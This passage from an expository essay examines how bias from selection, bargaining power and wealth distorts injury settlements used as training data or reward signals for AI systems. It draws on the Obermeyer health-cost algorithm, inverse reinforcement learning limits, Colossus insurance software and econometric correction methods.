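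Selection adds another error, which can widen or narrow the measured gap. If lawyers turn away quarry workers whose claims are worth less than $240,000, only the sickest workers appear in the data. This raises their average payment and makes the gap between the diseases look smaller. A developer who found no gap could not conclude that the data were sound, because the two errors may have cancelled out.

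The true difference may even be the reverse. Sommers and Cheek, in *Noneconomic Tort Damages and Biased Beliefs About Vulnerability to Harm*, cite research suggesting that poverty, if anything, makes the same injury worse, because people with low incomes often lack the resources that help others recover. They also suspect that people who set damages tend to believe the opposite, a belief they call the "thick skin bias". If they are right, even the part of an award that pays for pain would understate the quarry workers' suffering.

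### Why deleting income does not help

A developer who worries about wages can't remove their influence by deleting them from the inputs. A column deleted from X still affects Y, and the model will capture as much of that effect as the other columns allow. The model in the example attributed the wage gap to the disease because wages were never among its inputs.

Suppose that in one postcode 90% of claimants earn $150,000 and the rest earn $40,000, while in another the shares are reversed. The average wages are $139,000 and $51,000. If payments rise by $1.50 for each extra dollar of wages, the model will add $132,000 to its prediction for anyone from the richer postcode.

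The developer can delete the postcode too, but medical bills are harder to leave out. A $40,000 bill may reflect a bad fracture or an expensive hospital, so deleting it removes evidence about the injury as well as the patient's income. In an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus call this approach of deleting data "fairness through unawareness". They object that most data are biased, so researchers must either remove everything or keep biased data.

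The best-known real example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues, which the same reader reprints. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, such as visits from a dedicated team of nurses. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year and did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and his co-authors compared its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital with the patients' later costs and health.

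The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but it underestimated Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. This happened because the hospital's Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in costs partly to barriers that keep poorer patients from care and partly to how the health system treats Black patients.

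They then trained new models in the same way, again without race, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but still fairly good at it.

Obermeyer and his co-authors could find the problem only because they had hospital records of blood pressure, blood sugar and diagnoses to compare with the costs. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, used the same example to test a method for detecting a distorted label in a sample of only 1,024 patients. That method also compares several candidate labels, and a developer who has only settlements has no second label to compare them with.

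### Forecasting awards in Strasbourg

As the cost algorithm illustrates, a perfect forecast of payments would reproduce every distortion in them. A developer can often improve a forecast with information that has nothing to do with harm. For example, adding the claimant's savings or the defendant's policy limit to the disease model would reduce its errors. The lawsuit forecasts by Lera and his co-authors have the same limitation.

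Awards by the European Court of Human Rights show this with real data. Pu and colleagues built their collection of 14,575 judgments to test how well models predict what the court awards for suffering. They gave the models the facts of the case, the rights the state had violated, and economic data about the country, but not the amount the applicant had claimed or the court's reasoning about compensation. They trained the models on judgments up to July 2019 and tested them on 2,897 judgments from December 2021 onwards.

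Always guessing the median award from the training data gave an average error of €11,006. The best model, which combined many decision trees, had an average error of €9,881, an improvement of only 10.2%. Of the 16 set-ups in the main comparison that used large language models or agents with instructions but no training on the task, one beat the constant guess. The worst, GPT-5.4 with a simple prompt, had an average error of €25,438.

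Much of the prediction error came from cases with no award and cases with very large ones. About a third of the test cases ended with no award, often for reasons missing from the models' input. Awards above €50,000 made up only 4% of the cases but accounted for about half of the best model's total error. Some language models also multiplied a plausible sum by the number of applicants. In a case with 195 applicants, the court awarded €7,500 and one model predicted €1.5 million.

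The researchers then gave the applicants' claims and the court's reasoning on compensation to two agents, which are language models that can look things up with tools. One agent's average error fell from €18,220 to €8,810 and the other's from €16,571 to €8,819. Both also became almost perfect at recognising awards of zero. They improved without any new evidence of how much the applicants had suffered. The claims act as a starting point or a ceiling, and the reasoning often shows why an applicant will receive nothing.

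The poor results without this information do not prove that the court ignores suffering when it sets awards. Better models might find patterns that these missed, and the best model ranked the awards considerably better than it predicted their size. Pu and her co-authors also note that several different awards may be legally defensible on the same facts, so a reasonable prediction can still count as an error. They describe the benchmark as a test of predicting the court's past practice and do not treat the awards as the correct price of an injury.

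### Inferring values from decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer the values behind the payments, but it may not solve this problem because several sets of values can produce the same decisions.

Suppose a judge awards $60,000 for the pain of a broken wrist and $300,000 for the pain of a lost arm. At least three explanations fit every award she makes. She may think losing an arm is five times as bad and award what she thinks is right. She may have no opinion and copy what other judges awarded last year. Or she may want her awards to be as unjust as possible but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants.

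Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is general. They split a person into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees only π, and for any reward function, some planner would produce π. Whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, there is a reward function that fits her behaviour and under which the system's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

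Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the data, fails here. The spiteful judge is almost as simple to describe as the sincere one, because her description needs only two extra minus signs. If −p is the planner that does the opposite of p, then (−p)(−R) = p(R). An explanation in which the judge wants nothing and just follows a fixed pattern is simpler still. This part of their argument is less formal than the theorem, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to write the description, and they have to assume a reasonable one.

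Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the spiteful judge is implausible. People rule her out using assumptions they share about each other, but an algorithm has to get those assumptions from outside the data. For damages, it is harder to choose between the sincere judge and the one who copies, because both are believable. The Strasbourg court's internal tables of amounts suggest that copying is common.

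Developers normally settle such questions by assuming a model of the decision-maker. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when that model is wrong, as it nearly always is. Most methods assume that people are indifferent to risk and discount the future at a steady rate. Suppose a claimant has an even chance of winning $100,000 and settles for $30,000 because she can't afford to lose. An observer who knows the odds but assumes she is indifferent to risk will conclude that she expected at most $60,000 if she won. Such an observer would also underestimate what the two claimants who settled for $54,400 and $30,300 over the same injury expected to win, and these errors would mainly affect people without savings.

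Mistakes about which options were available can be even worse. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic. A judge whose state caps damages for pain at $250,000 may award that sum both for a badly scarred face and for paralysis. An observer who doesn't know about the cap would infer that she considers them equally bad. Other experiments that Skalse and Abate review found that more realistic models of human behaviour reduce the errors. But a developer who tries to learn both the judge's habits and her values from the same awards faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

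*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who makes mistakes at first but whose average loss per decision, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. It proves that an observer can work out which action is best for that person, but that no method can guarantee learning how much better it is than the alternatives. For example, if an insurer tries different opening offers and settles on $28,000, that choice shows that $28,000 works well for the insurer, but not how much it would lose by offering $35,000.

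The observer can learn more from a person whose mistakes follow a known pattern. A common assumption is that she chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(βR(a)), where R(a) is the action's reward and β measures how consistently she chooses well. If she picks one offer three times as often as another, the difference in reward is ln(3)/β, which is 1.1 if β is 1 and 0.11 if β is 10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β can recover the rewards over time, if the person's own estimates of them also become accurate. The result therefore depends on knowing a good deal about the decision-maker beforehand.

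Inverse reinforcement learning can still work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used it on 110 million trips in Google Maps to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The recommended routes improved by 16 to 24%. A traveller who picks a slow road sits in the traffic herself, so her choice is evidence of how much she minds it. But a claims handler who offers $28,000 for a broken wrist doesn't have the injury, so even a perfect method would recover what the payment was worth to the insurer, not how bad the injury was for the claimant.

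Imitating decisions requires much less than understanding them. Rawat and Rust compare inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of economics that also infers preferences from choices. Machine-learning researchers mainly want to train AI systems from expert demonstrations, whereas the economists mainly want to predict the effects of untried policies, for which copying past choices is often not enough. A model that copies past settlements may forecast next year's well and still fail when a state introduces a cap. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a related problem with AI systems. An observer who is unsure how a system understands its environment may be unable to tell which of several actions it will take after conditions change.

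### Asking a language model for the amount

A developer could skip the records and ask a general language model what an injury is worth. Its training data presumably includes many accounts of verdicts and settlements, so its estimates may carry the same distortions even though nobody trained it specifically on claims.

Tests of this approach mostly measure whether the estimates are consistent. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues (2026) asked six models to assess 1,388 claims for damaged vehicles from a photograph and details of the car. They repeated each claim with different entries for the claimant's gender, with and without a name, and with and without a written account of the accident, for a total of 133,248 assessments. When the models had all the information, none treated men and women significantly differently. However, GPT-4o gave $128 to $288 more to claimants whose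 gender was "not specified" when the prompt included a name. Without the name, it favoured non-binary claimants over men. Three models showed no significant differences under any condition.

Huang and colleagues had no correct amounts to compare against, so they compared each model's answers with each other. A single adjuster usually decides a claim, and the researchers warn against treating such decisions as the truth. A model that passes their test gives a man and a woman the same sum for the same dented door, but the sum could be wrong for both. The test covers car damage, which has repair bills. It would be harder to tell whether a consistent answer about pain was right.

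Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, compared language models with people, though on a different question. They asked hundreds of people to rate from 0 to 10 how incriminating a confession was, then asked three models to answer as jurors with the same backgrounds. Individual people differed from the human average by 2.03 points. The models' errors ranged from 2.52 points for GPT-4.1 to 3.36 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's ratings were 2.34 points too low on average, so averaging over more simulated jurors would not have removed the error. Some models did worse when imitating jurors with low incomes or less education. These models are no longer the newest, and an open model the researchers trained on the human answers did considerably better. If the same training works for damages, it would bring the estimates closer to what jurors award, including any bias the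 jurors have.

### Colossus, software tuned on settlements

Insurers based offers on past settlements long before language models existed. Computer Sciences Corporation developed Colossus, a program that helps adjusters value bodily injuries after car accidents. According to the insurance trade group CLM, nearly a quarter of the 100 largest American insurers used it around the time of a regulatory settlement in 2010.

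Colossus was a rule-based program with about 600 injury profiles. An adjuster entered the diagnosis, treatment and outlook, and the program assigned points for severity. The insurer set a dollar value for each point, and the program multiplied the two to suggest a payment range. It did not assess medical bills, lost wages or fault. Insurers periodically "tuned" the dollar values to match recent settlements of similar claims.

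If a broken wrist scores 60 points, an insurer that pays $800 a point in one region and $600 in another would value it at $48,000 in the first and $36,000 in the second. The points are meant to describe the injury, while the dollar values reflect what claimants in each region have been accepting. Separating the two is better than using a model that predicts the payment in one step, because someone who distrusts the dollar values can still examine the points.

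In 2009 insurance regulators began an 18-month examination of how Allstate, one of the largest American car insurers, used the program. Allstate handed over data on nearly two million injury claims. The examiners found that the company had failed to tune Colossus uniformly across its regions, according to the New York State Insurance Department's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Regulatory Settlement over Bodily Injury Claims Handling* (2010). A New York official told CLM that regional managers had too much discretion, and that some left out important data such as jury verdicts. But the regulators found "no systemic underpayment". Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states, and Claims Journal reported that the money would go towards training examiners. The company also agreed to tell claimants that it might use the software, not to require adjusters to settle solely on the program's figure,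 and not to reward them for settling near it.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Insurers Can Manipulate Computer Systems to Broadly Underpay Injury Claims* (2012) presents a report with a more serious accusation, that insurers could tune Colossus to reach a savings target chosen in advance. Mark Romano, the report's main author, had been an expert on Colossus at Allstate and a related insurer for almost ten years. In court records that the federation cites, one executive of the software company mentioned 15% as an example, and another said some clients saved around 19%.

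The report also alleges that insurers could remove expensive claims from the data used for tuning. If nine people settle for $20,000 each and one for $100,000, the average is $28,000. Removing the largest settlement lowers the average to $20,000, and every later claimant with that injury receives a lower valuation.

The insurers might have been paying too much before, so savings of 19% do not prove that anyone was underpaid. The federation is also an advocacy group. But it objected that the regulators had examined only one insurer and one program, and their finding about Allstate does not clear the other insurers. The dispute is hard to settle because neither side had an independent measure of fair compensation for the injuries.

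The 2010 agreement didn't supply one either. Under it, according to CLM, Allstate was to aim for a "payment rate" as close to 1.00 as possible, apparently the ratio of what Allstate paid to what Colossus recommended. Adjusters had seen the recommendation before they negotiated, so the ratio could be close to 1.00 even if both amounts were too low. The tuning audit also left out claims that ended with no payment and claims paid at the policy limit. Payments at the limit are poor evidence of an injury's value, but excluding them also excludes many of the worst injuries.

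### Machines that minimise liability

An insurer uses predicted payments to decide what to offer after an accident, but a machine could also use them to decide which accidents to risk. In *Amoral Machines* (2017), the legal scholar Bryan Casey argues that companies will design self-driving cars to minimise legal liability, regardless of what philosophers conclude about the trolley problem.

The idea has some appeal. If a company had to pay the full cost of every injury it caused, a car that minimised expected liability would take other people's injuries as seriously as its owner's costs. Legislators could also change its behaviour by changing the law. The trouble is that expected liability depends on more than the injury:

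expected liability = chance of injury × chance that the victim claims and is paid × average payment.

Suppose a delivery vehicle can drive past a retirement home or through a business district. Near the home, it has a 4 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone, and a tenth of victims obtain compensation, averaging $60,000. In the business district, the chance is 1 in 100,000, and half of victims obtain compensation, averaging $200,000. The expected liability is $0.24 a trip on the first route and $1.00 on the second. A vehicle that minimizes expected liability will drive past the retirement home, although it is four times as likely to injure someone there.

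Casey's companies would choose this route to save money. A developer who wanted to reduce injuries could build the same vehicle by accident if she divided total payments by the number of injuries, as in the example of the Swedish hip patients. Her reward model would put the average injury at $6,000 near the home and $100,000 in the business district.

### When the model's payments become its data

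The distortions can grow once people act on a model's predictions. Suppose an insurer's model values a certain injury at $50,000. Adjusters treat the figure as a ceiling and settle 3% below it on average, and each year the insurer retrains the model on the latest settlements. After ten years the model values the injury at about $36,900, although neither the injury nor the law has changed. An annual accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because each year's predictions are within about 3% of the payments. The valuation can also rise over time if claimants' lawyers obtain it and treat it as a minimum.

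Training data that includes amounts the model did not influence can stop the drift. If a fifth of the data each year consists of verdicts that still average $50,000, the valuation levels off at about $44,600. The missing jury verdicts at Allstate therefore matter, because verdicts were one of the few sources of amounts that Colossus had not helped to set. Even verdicts are not fully independent of the model if claimants with strong cases accept its offer and only unusual disputes go to trial.

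Retraining does not always make a bias worse. Huang and her co-authors cite Hu and colleagues' (2026) study of small loans, which traced how human bias entered a model through its training data and changed over repeated rounds. Even algorithms that were not designed to be fair could reduce the bias in the human decisions. But a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repays, and can correct a model that overestimated her risk of default. An insurer that pays $36,900 for an injury learns that the claimant accepted the money, but usually learns nothing more about how badly she was hurt.

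## Correcting the data for selection, bargaining power and wealth

Economists have methods for correcting for selection, bargaining power and wealth, and they have tried some of them on real injury claims. Each method needs an assumption about something missing from the records, such as how serious the unclaimed injuries were. The records alone usually can't show whether the assumption is true.

### Reweighting the recorded cases

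Reweighting lets each recorded case stand for similar cases that left no record. Suppose a review of hospital notes finds 1,000 injured patients, half of them under 65. Fifty of the younger patients claimed and received an average of $80,000, while 10 of the older patients claimed and received an average of $40,000. The average of these 60 payments is about $73,300. But only 10% of the younger patients and 2% of the older patients claimed, so each younger claimant stands for 10 injured patients and each older claimant stands for 50. The average falls to $60,000 with these weights.

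In general, if p(X) is the chance that an injury with characteristics X leaves a record, the estimate is

Σ (Yᵢ / p(Xᵢ)) ÷ Σ (1 / p(Xᵢ)),

where both sums run over the recorded cases. Estimating p(X) takes a separate count of injuries, such as the hospital review in this example.

The method assumes that, among people with the same X, those who didn't claim would have received the same on average as those who did. That is doubtful if X is only age, because people claim more often when they are badly hurt. If the 490 older patients who didn't claim had milder injuries that would have brought $20,000 each, the true average for all 1,000 patients would be about $50,200. Adding severity to X would remove this error if the hospital notes describe severity well enough.

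Reweighting also works badly when claims are very rare. In the Swedish hip study, patients claimed for 0.3% of major preventable injuries after urgent surgery, so each claim would stand for about 333 injuries, compared with about 8 after planned surgery. One unusual payment could then change the whole estimate. And if every lawyer turns away retirees with a certain injury, there is no recorded case to reweight.

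### Heckman's two-step correction

Claimants may also differ from other injured people in ways that nobody wrote down, such as how much pain they are in. The economist James Heckman published a correction for this problem in 1979. It uses one equation for whether an injury leaves a record and another for the amount:

recorded if Zγ + u > 0

Y = Xβ + e

Z and X are characteristics of the case, and u and e cover everything unobserved. Heckman assumed that u and e follow normal distributions and may be correlated. If people with unexpectedly large losses are also unexpectedly likely to claim, the correlation ρ is positive. With σ as the standard deviation of e, and that of u set to 1, the average recorded amount is

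E[Y | X, Z, recorded] = Xβ + ρσ × λ(Zγ), where λ(c) = φ(c) / Φ(c).

Here φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the cumulative distribution. The last term is the error from selection, and λ is larger when fewer injuries leave a record. The researcher first uses everyone who was injured to estimate the chance of a record, and calculates λ for each recorded case. She then regresses the recorded amounts on X and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and Xβ is the estimated average for all injured people, including those who never claimed.

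Suppose a health agency randomly chooses half of a country's districts and sends injured patients there a letter explaining how to claim. In those districts, 50% of injured patients claim, and they receive $68,000 on average. Elsewhere, 20% claim and receive $80,000 on average. The lower average makes sense if the letter mostly brings in people with milder injuries. λ is 0.80 when 50% of patients claim and 1.40 when 20% do, so ρσ is $12,000 ÷ 0.60 = $20,000. The average for all injured patients is then $68,000 − 0.80 × $20,000 = $52,000.

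The letter is essential because it affects whether people claim but not how much an injury would bring. Without a variable like it in Z, λ depends on the same characteristics as Xβ. Because λ is also close to a straight line over much of its range, the regression can hardly separate the two, and any separation comes from the assumed shape of the normal curve.

Such variables are hard to find outside an experiment. The Finnish osteoarthritis society tells its members how to file a claim, which probably makes them more likely to do so, but they may also have worse joints than other patients. Even the letter would be unsuitable if it told patients how much to ask for. The estimate of $52,000 also assumes that a normal curve describes the half of patients who did not claim even with a letter.

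### Worst-case bounds

A developer who doesn't trust these assumptions can instead calculate the lowest and highest averages that the data allow, an approach the economist Charles Manski developed. Suppose 20% of injured people claim, their injuries are valued at $80,000 on average, and every injury's value lies between $0 and $200,000. If all the other injuries were worth nothing, the average over all injured people would be 0.2 × $80,000 = $16,000. If they were all worth $200,000, it would be $16,000 + 0.8 × $200,000 = $176,000.

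The true average could be anywhere in between. More claims of the same kind would not narrow the range, because its width depends only on the share of people who are missing and on the highest and lowest possible values. At the 2.5% claiming rate in Utah and Colorado, the range would be $2,000 to $197,000.

The range narrows considerably under the mild assumption that claimants are on average hurt at least as badly as non-claimants, because the average for everyone then can't exceed $80,000. The RAND survey's finding about severity supports this assumption for injuries in general, but the assumption is riskier for elderly patients, who rarely claim even when they are badly hurt. The upper limit of $200,000 is also an assumption, and a few catastrophic injuries could exceed it.

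A wide range may still be enough for a decision. The supermarket's cleaning system saves money by mopping during opening hours as long as a broken wrist costs less than $80,000. If the range for a broken wrist were $16,000 to $80,000, its developers could let it mop during those hours without knowing the exact figure, but they would need better data if the range extended to $176,000.

Bounds, like the other two methods, only fill in amounts for the people who are missing. If claimants' payments measure harm poorly, the corrected average will also measure it poorly.

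### Estimating the judgment behind a settlement

To remove the effect of bargaining from a settlement, a developer has to infer from the payment what judgment the two sides expected. Economists do this with structural models, which specify rules for how each side bargains. They then find the parameter values that best fit the recorded outcomes.

In *Settlement Out of Court*, Danzon and Lillard (1983) built one of the first such models for individual claims, using insurers' files on 5,832 American malpractice claims closed in 1974 and 1976. Patients dropped 43% of the claims without payment, settled 51% and took 7% to a verdict. The average award at trial was $102,000, and the average settlement was $26,000.

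For each claim, the model contains an award that a jury would give if the patient won, a minimum A that the patient would accept and a maximum M that the defendant would offer. The files show none of these for a settled claim, but a settlement implies that A was below M, and a trial implies that A was above it. The settlement is

S = M^g × A^(1−g),

where g measures the patient's bargaining power. Danzon and Lillard estimated all the equations together, with an extended version of Heckman's correction for the fact that settled and tried claims are not random samples.

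They found that claims settle for an average of 74% of the potential verdict and that g is 0.87, so settlements are close to the most that defendants would pay. With the same g, the supermarket shopper would have received about $58,300 instead of $47,000. The cases that patients won at trial had larger potential awards, and this difference explained over three times as much of the gap between verdicts and settlements as the tendency to settle for less than the potential verdict.

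The model also gives a rough estimate of how strong the settled claims were. If a trial costs each side a share α of the potential verdict V, the patient's chance of winning is

P = (S / V) × e^(−α(2g − 1)).

Among claims that settled, S / V was about 0.77. With g at 0.87 and costs at 30% of the verdict, P is 62%. Other plausible values put P between 57% and 77%. Patients won only 28% of the claims that went to trial, so the settled claims were apparently much stronger than the tried ones.

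A developer could train a model on the estimated verdicts, which exist for every claim, instead of the settlements. But the estimates depend on assumptions about which factors affect the bargaining but not the verdict. For example, Danzon and Lillard assume that a legal limit on lawyers' fees changes the minimum the patient will accept but not what a jury would award. The letter in Heckman's method has to meet the same requirement. Danzon and Lillard's assumption fails if lawyers who earn less also prepare their cases less thoroughly.

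For lack of data and computing power, they also had to assume that the patient's chance of winning does not affect what either side will settle for. That is hard to believe. For settled claims, the model's direct estimate of the patient's chance of winning was only 22%, which they call implausibly low.

The estimate of bargaining power is also fragile. The model assumes that a patient who dropped a claim would have accepted less than a dollar. Because patients dropped so many claims, this assumption lowers the estimated minimums, and a low minimum makes any settlement look generous. Suppose a defendant would have paid up to $60,000 and the claim settled for $50,000. If the patient's minimum was $30,000, g is 0.74. If it was $3,000, g is 0.94. Danzon and Lillard acknowledge that g may be sensitive to their assumptions and that they cannot test the model directly.

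Even a correct model would be imprecise for individual claims. The characteristics in the files explained 43% of the variation in the logarithm of potential verdicts. Based on the published variances, a prediction that is off by one standard deviation is about four times the actual value or a quarter of it.

### A different split from similar records

Later models use different rules. *Estimating a Bargaining Model with Asymmetric Information* assumes one side of a malpractice dispute has private information. In *Bargaining with Optimism*, Merlo and Tang (2016) assume the two sides disagree because each is too hopeful about the trial. Their draft used 8,765 Florida malpractice cases filed between 1978 and 1998. The published study used 6,405 cases from 1984 to 1999, according to Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019).

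In their model, the doctor's side makes a single offer that is just enough for the patient to accept:

S = δ^T × μ × C,

where C is the potential award, μ is the patient's belief about the chance of winning, T is the wait until trial and δ is the discount factor for each period of waiting. The records do not give T reliably. Merlo and Tang assume that cases filed in the same county and month have the same wait, and use the similarities among those cases to work out its effect.

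In the draft results, patients with minor injuries put their chance of winning at 46% on average, and claimants put it at 91% when the patient had died. Doctors put their own chance at 58% for minor injuries and 12% for deaths. The published version of *Bargaining with Optimism* also reports that patients are more optimistic, and doctors more pessimistic, when injuries are more severe.

These beliefs may partly reflect bargaining power. The model gives the patient no share of the surplus, so if a patient bargained well and received more than her minimum, the model would attribute the extra money to optimism. Danzon and Lillard's estimates imply instead that patients get most of the surplus. A $50,000 settlement would imply under the first model that the patient's minimum was $50,000, and under Danzon and Lillard's that the defendant would have paid little more than that. A developer who uses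 either model should check how much the corrected values change under the other.

### What trial results can still show

Win rates can often show whether one court treats claimants better than another, or whether a new law changed anything, which is sometimes all a developer needs to know. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, show that selection often reduces differences in win rates without removing them. This can hold in the standard screening and signalling models, and also in the model of Priest and Klein, who believed that selection made win rates useless even for these comparisons.

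In the earlier example of 1,000 disputes, selection shrank a 40-point difference in win rates to 8 points, so comparing trials would greatly understate the difference. The comparison also requires similar disputes in both groups. It is most convincing when a court assigns cases to judges at random, because a difference in win rates is then unlikely to come from the cases. In their later review, Klerman and Lee point to the many studies in which outcomes vary with a judge's race, gender or appointing president, which could not happen if selection removed all such differences. A comparison over time is weaker, since a new law may also change which injuries people claim for.

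Researchers can also estimate the selection itself. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, used differences between judges in trial rates and plaintiff win rates to estimate the legal standard, how unequal the stakes were and how uncertain the outcomes were. He inferred that tried cases were unrepresentative of filed ones. In injury and other tort cases, defendants had more at stake than plaintiffs, and outcomes were less certain than in contract or property cases. Developers who work with injury verdicts therefore have particular reason to avoid a correction that assumes equal stakes.

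These methods concern who wins, so they can help a developer correct for the strength of the claims but provide little information about the size of the harm.

### Weighting by income

An estimate of what a court would have awarded still depends on the victim's income. If the record lists lost earnings separately, the developer can measure them in working time. The two men with the same hand injury in the earlier example each lost 40% of their earning capacity for 30 years, equivalent to 12 years of full-time work. Multiplying 12 years by the same wage for both men gives them the same loss.

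Amounts that reflect what people would pay to avoid a harm need a different correction, because willingness to pay rises with wealth even when the harm is equal. Income weights count a dollar for more when it belongs to a poorer person. The US Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, gave federal agencies a formula for them in the 2023 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on comparing the costs and benefits of regulations:

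weight = (income / median income)^(−ε).

The elasticity ε describes how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as income rises. OMB set it at 1.4, so that a 1% higher income makes an extra dollar worth about 1.4% less to a person's wellbeing. With a median income of $75,000, the weights are:

| Income | ε = 1 | ε = 1.4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 3.00 | 4.66 | 9.00 |
| $50,000 | 1.50 | 1.76 | 2.25 |
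| $75,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $200,000 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| $1 million | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In the earlier example, people with $30,000 and $300,000 would pay $299 and $2,985 to avoid the same small injury. If their yearly incomes are the same amounts, an elasticity of 1 gives weights of 2.5 and 0.25, and both payments become about $750. The correction works because the example assumed logarithmic wellbeing, for which the elasticity is 1. With OMB's 1.4, the payments become about $1,080 and $430, and the poorer person's injury looks two and a half times as bad. The elasticity has to match how willingness to pay rises with income, and the developer must learn that from other data.

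Income weights can also distort values that needed no correction. Suppose juries award $60,000 for the pain of a broken wrist to each of two claimants, one earning $37,500 and the other $150,000. OMB's formula would turn these awards into about $158,000 and $23,000, though the jurors had treated the two people alike. OMB warned agencies against the same mistake with deaths, telling them not to apply income weights to the value of a statistical life because they already use one value for everybody.

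Choosing a weight is an ethical decision. Research can help estimate how much an extra dollar matters at different incomes, but it can't establish that a developer should count wellbeing instead of dollars, or count everyone's wellbeing equally. Using no weights is also a choice because, as OMB observed, an ordinary sum of costs and benefits gives a dollar the same value whoever receives it.

In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) distinguishes how income affects a person's wellbeing from the social value of improving that wellbeing, both of which weights are meant to reflect. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) recommends using weights for the falling value of an extra dollar as income rises, but not for concerns about how wellbeing is distributed. That limit is sensible for a developer who wants to measure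 harm, because a person may deserve priority for being poor, but her poverty doesn't make a broken wrist more painful.

Federal guidance no longer contains the formula. In January 2025 the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2023 circular had applied to proposed rules for less than a year.

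The weights had serious critics before then. In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's*, Viscusi (2024) calculates how they would value houses saved by flood or fire protection if every household owned a house worth one year's income. A $25,000 house would count as $116,400 and a $1 million house as $27,000. An agency might then spend $100,000 to save the cheaper house, even though its owner and the people paying would all be better off if she received $70,000 instead. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the weights in a letter to OMB.

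Viscusi's objection is about how to spend money, so it matters less to a researcher who only wants to compare how much two losses hurt. It does apply to a reward model that controls spending on safety. However, his alternative of paying people is less attractive for serious injuries, because cash is a better substitute for a house than for a working hand.

Weighting also has practical problems. An Equitable Growth (2025) brief that supports weighting cautions that the weights become very high at very low incomes. At $5,000 a year, OMB's formula gives a weight of 44, even if the person is a student whose income will soon rise. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, discuss the modelling and data problems that agencies would face. A basic problem with injury claims is that the files often omit income, which Danzon and Lillard found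 insurers seldom reported.

### Collecting better data

Better data can replace some of these assumptions. An injury register lists people who were hurt whether or not they claimed, so comparing it with the claims gives the probability that an injured person leaves a record, which reweighting requires. It can also include the severity of each injury. But a register built from hospital visits misses people who never sought treatment, and it doesn't show how bad an injury was for the person who had it.

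Compulsory closed-claim reports reveal payments that confidential settlements would otherwise hide. When a claim ends, the insurer must tell a public agency what it paid. The Texas database on policy limits and unpaid verdicts came from such reports. Black, Hyman and Silver (2009), in *The Effects of “Early Offers” in Medical Malpractice Cases*, used it to simulate a proposed rule that would encourage defendants to offer economic damages plus lawyers' fees early in a dispute. Researchers can also add information that insurers don't supply. *Variability in Medical Malpractice Payments* combined Florida's closed claims with an expert panel's judgments about liability. With such judgments, a developer can compare equally severe injuries with and without fault.

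These reports still cover only people who claimed, and insurers may fill them in carelessly. In Danzon and Lillard's data, a 10% larger financial loss went with a potential verdict only about 4.4% larger. Juries may undercompensate large losses, but errors in the insurers' estimates of those losses would produce the same pattern, and nobody could tell from the files which explanation was right. A useful reporting law would therefore require insurers to report the policy limit, the victim's income, the severity of the injury and separate amounts for each type of loss, and to file a report even when they paid nothing.

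Valuation surveys come closest to measuring the harm itself. Researchers describe the same injuries to many people, including people who have never made a claim, and ask how bad each one would be. They can ask what respondents would pay to avoid each injury, but the answers will again rise with wealth. Time trade-off questions use years of life instead of money. If someone considers ten years with a painful wrist as good as nine and a half years in full health, she equates each year of pain with losing 5% of a healthy year.

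Surveys have biases of their own. Respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and an amount mentioned in the question can anchor their answers, as it does for jurors. Many people also give nearly the same answer for small and large reductions in risk. If they would pay $500 to remove either a 1 in 10,000 or a 5 in 10,000 risk of death, the first answer implies a value of a statistical life of $5 million and the second implies $1 million.

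The answers also depend on whom researchers ask. People who live with a disability often rate it as less bad than healthy people imagine. Healthy people may overlook how much they would adapt, but those who have adapted may no longer notice everything they lost. A developer has to decide whose answers count, which is partly an ethical decision too.

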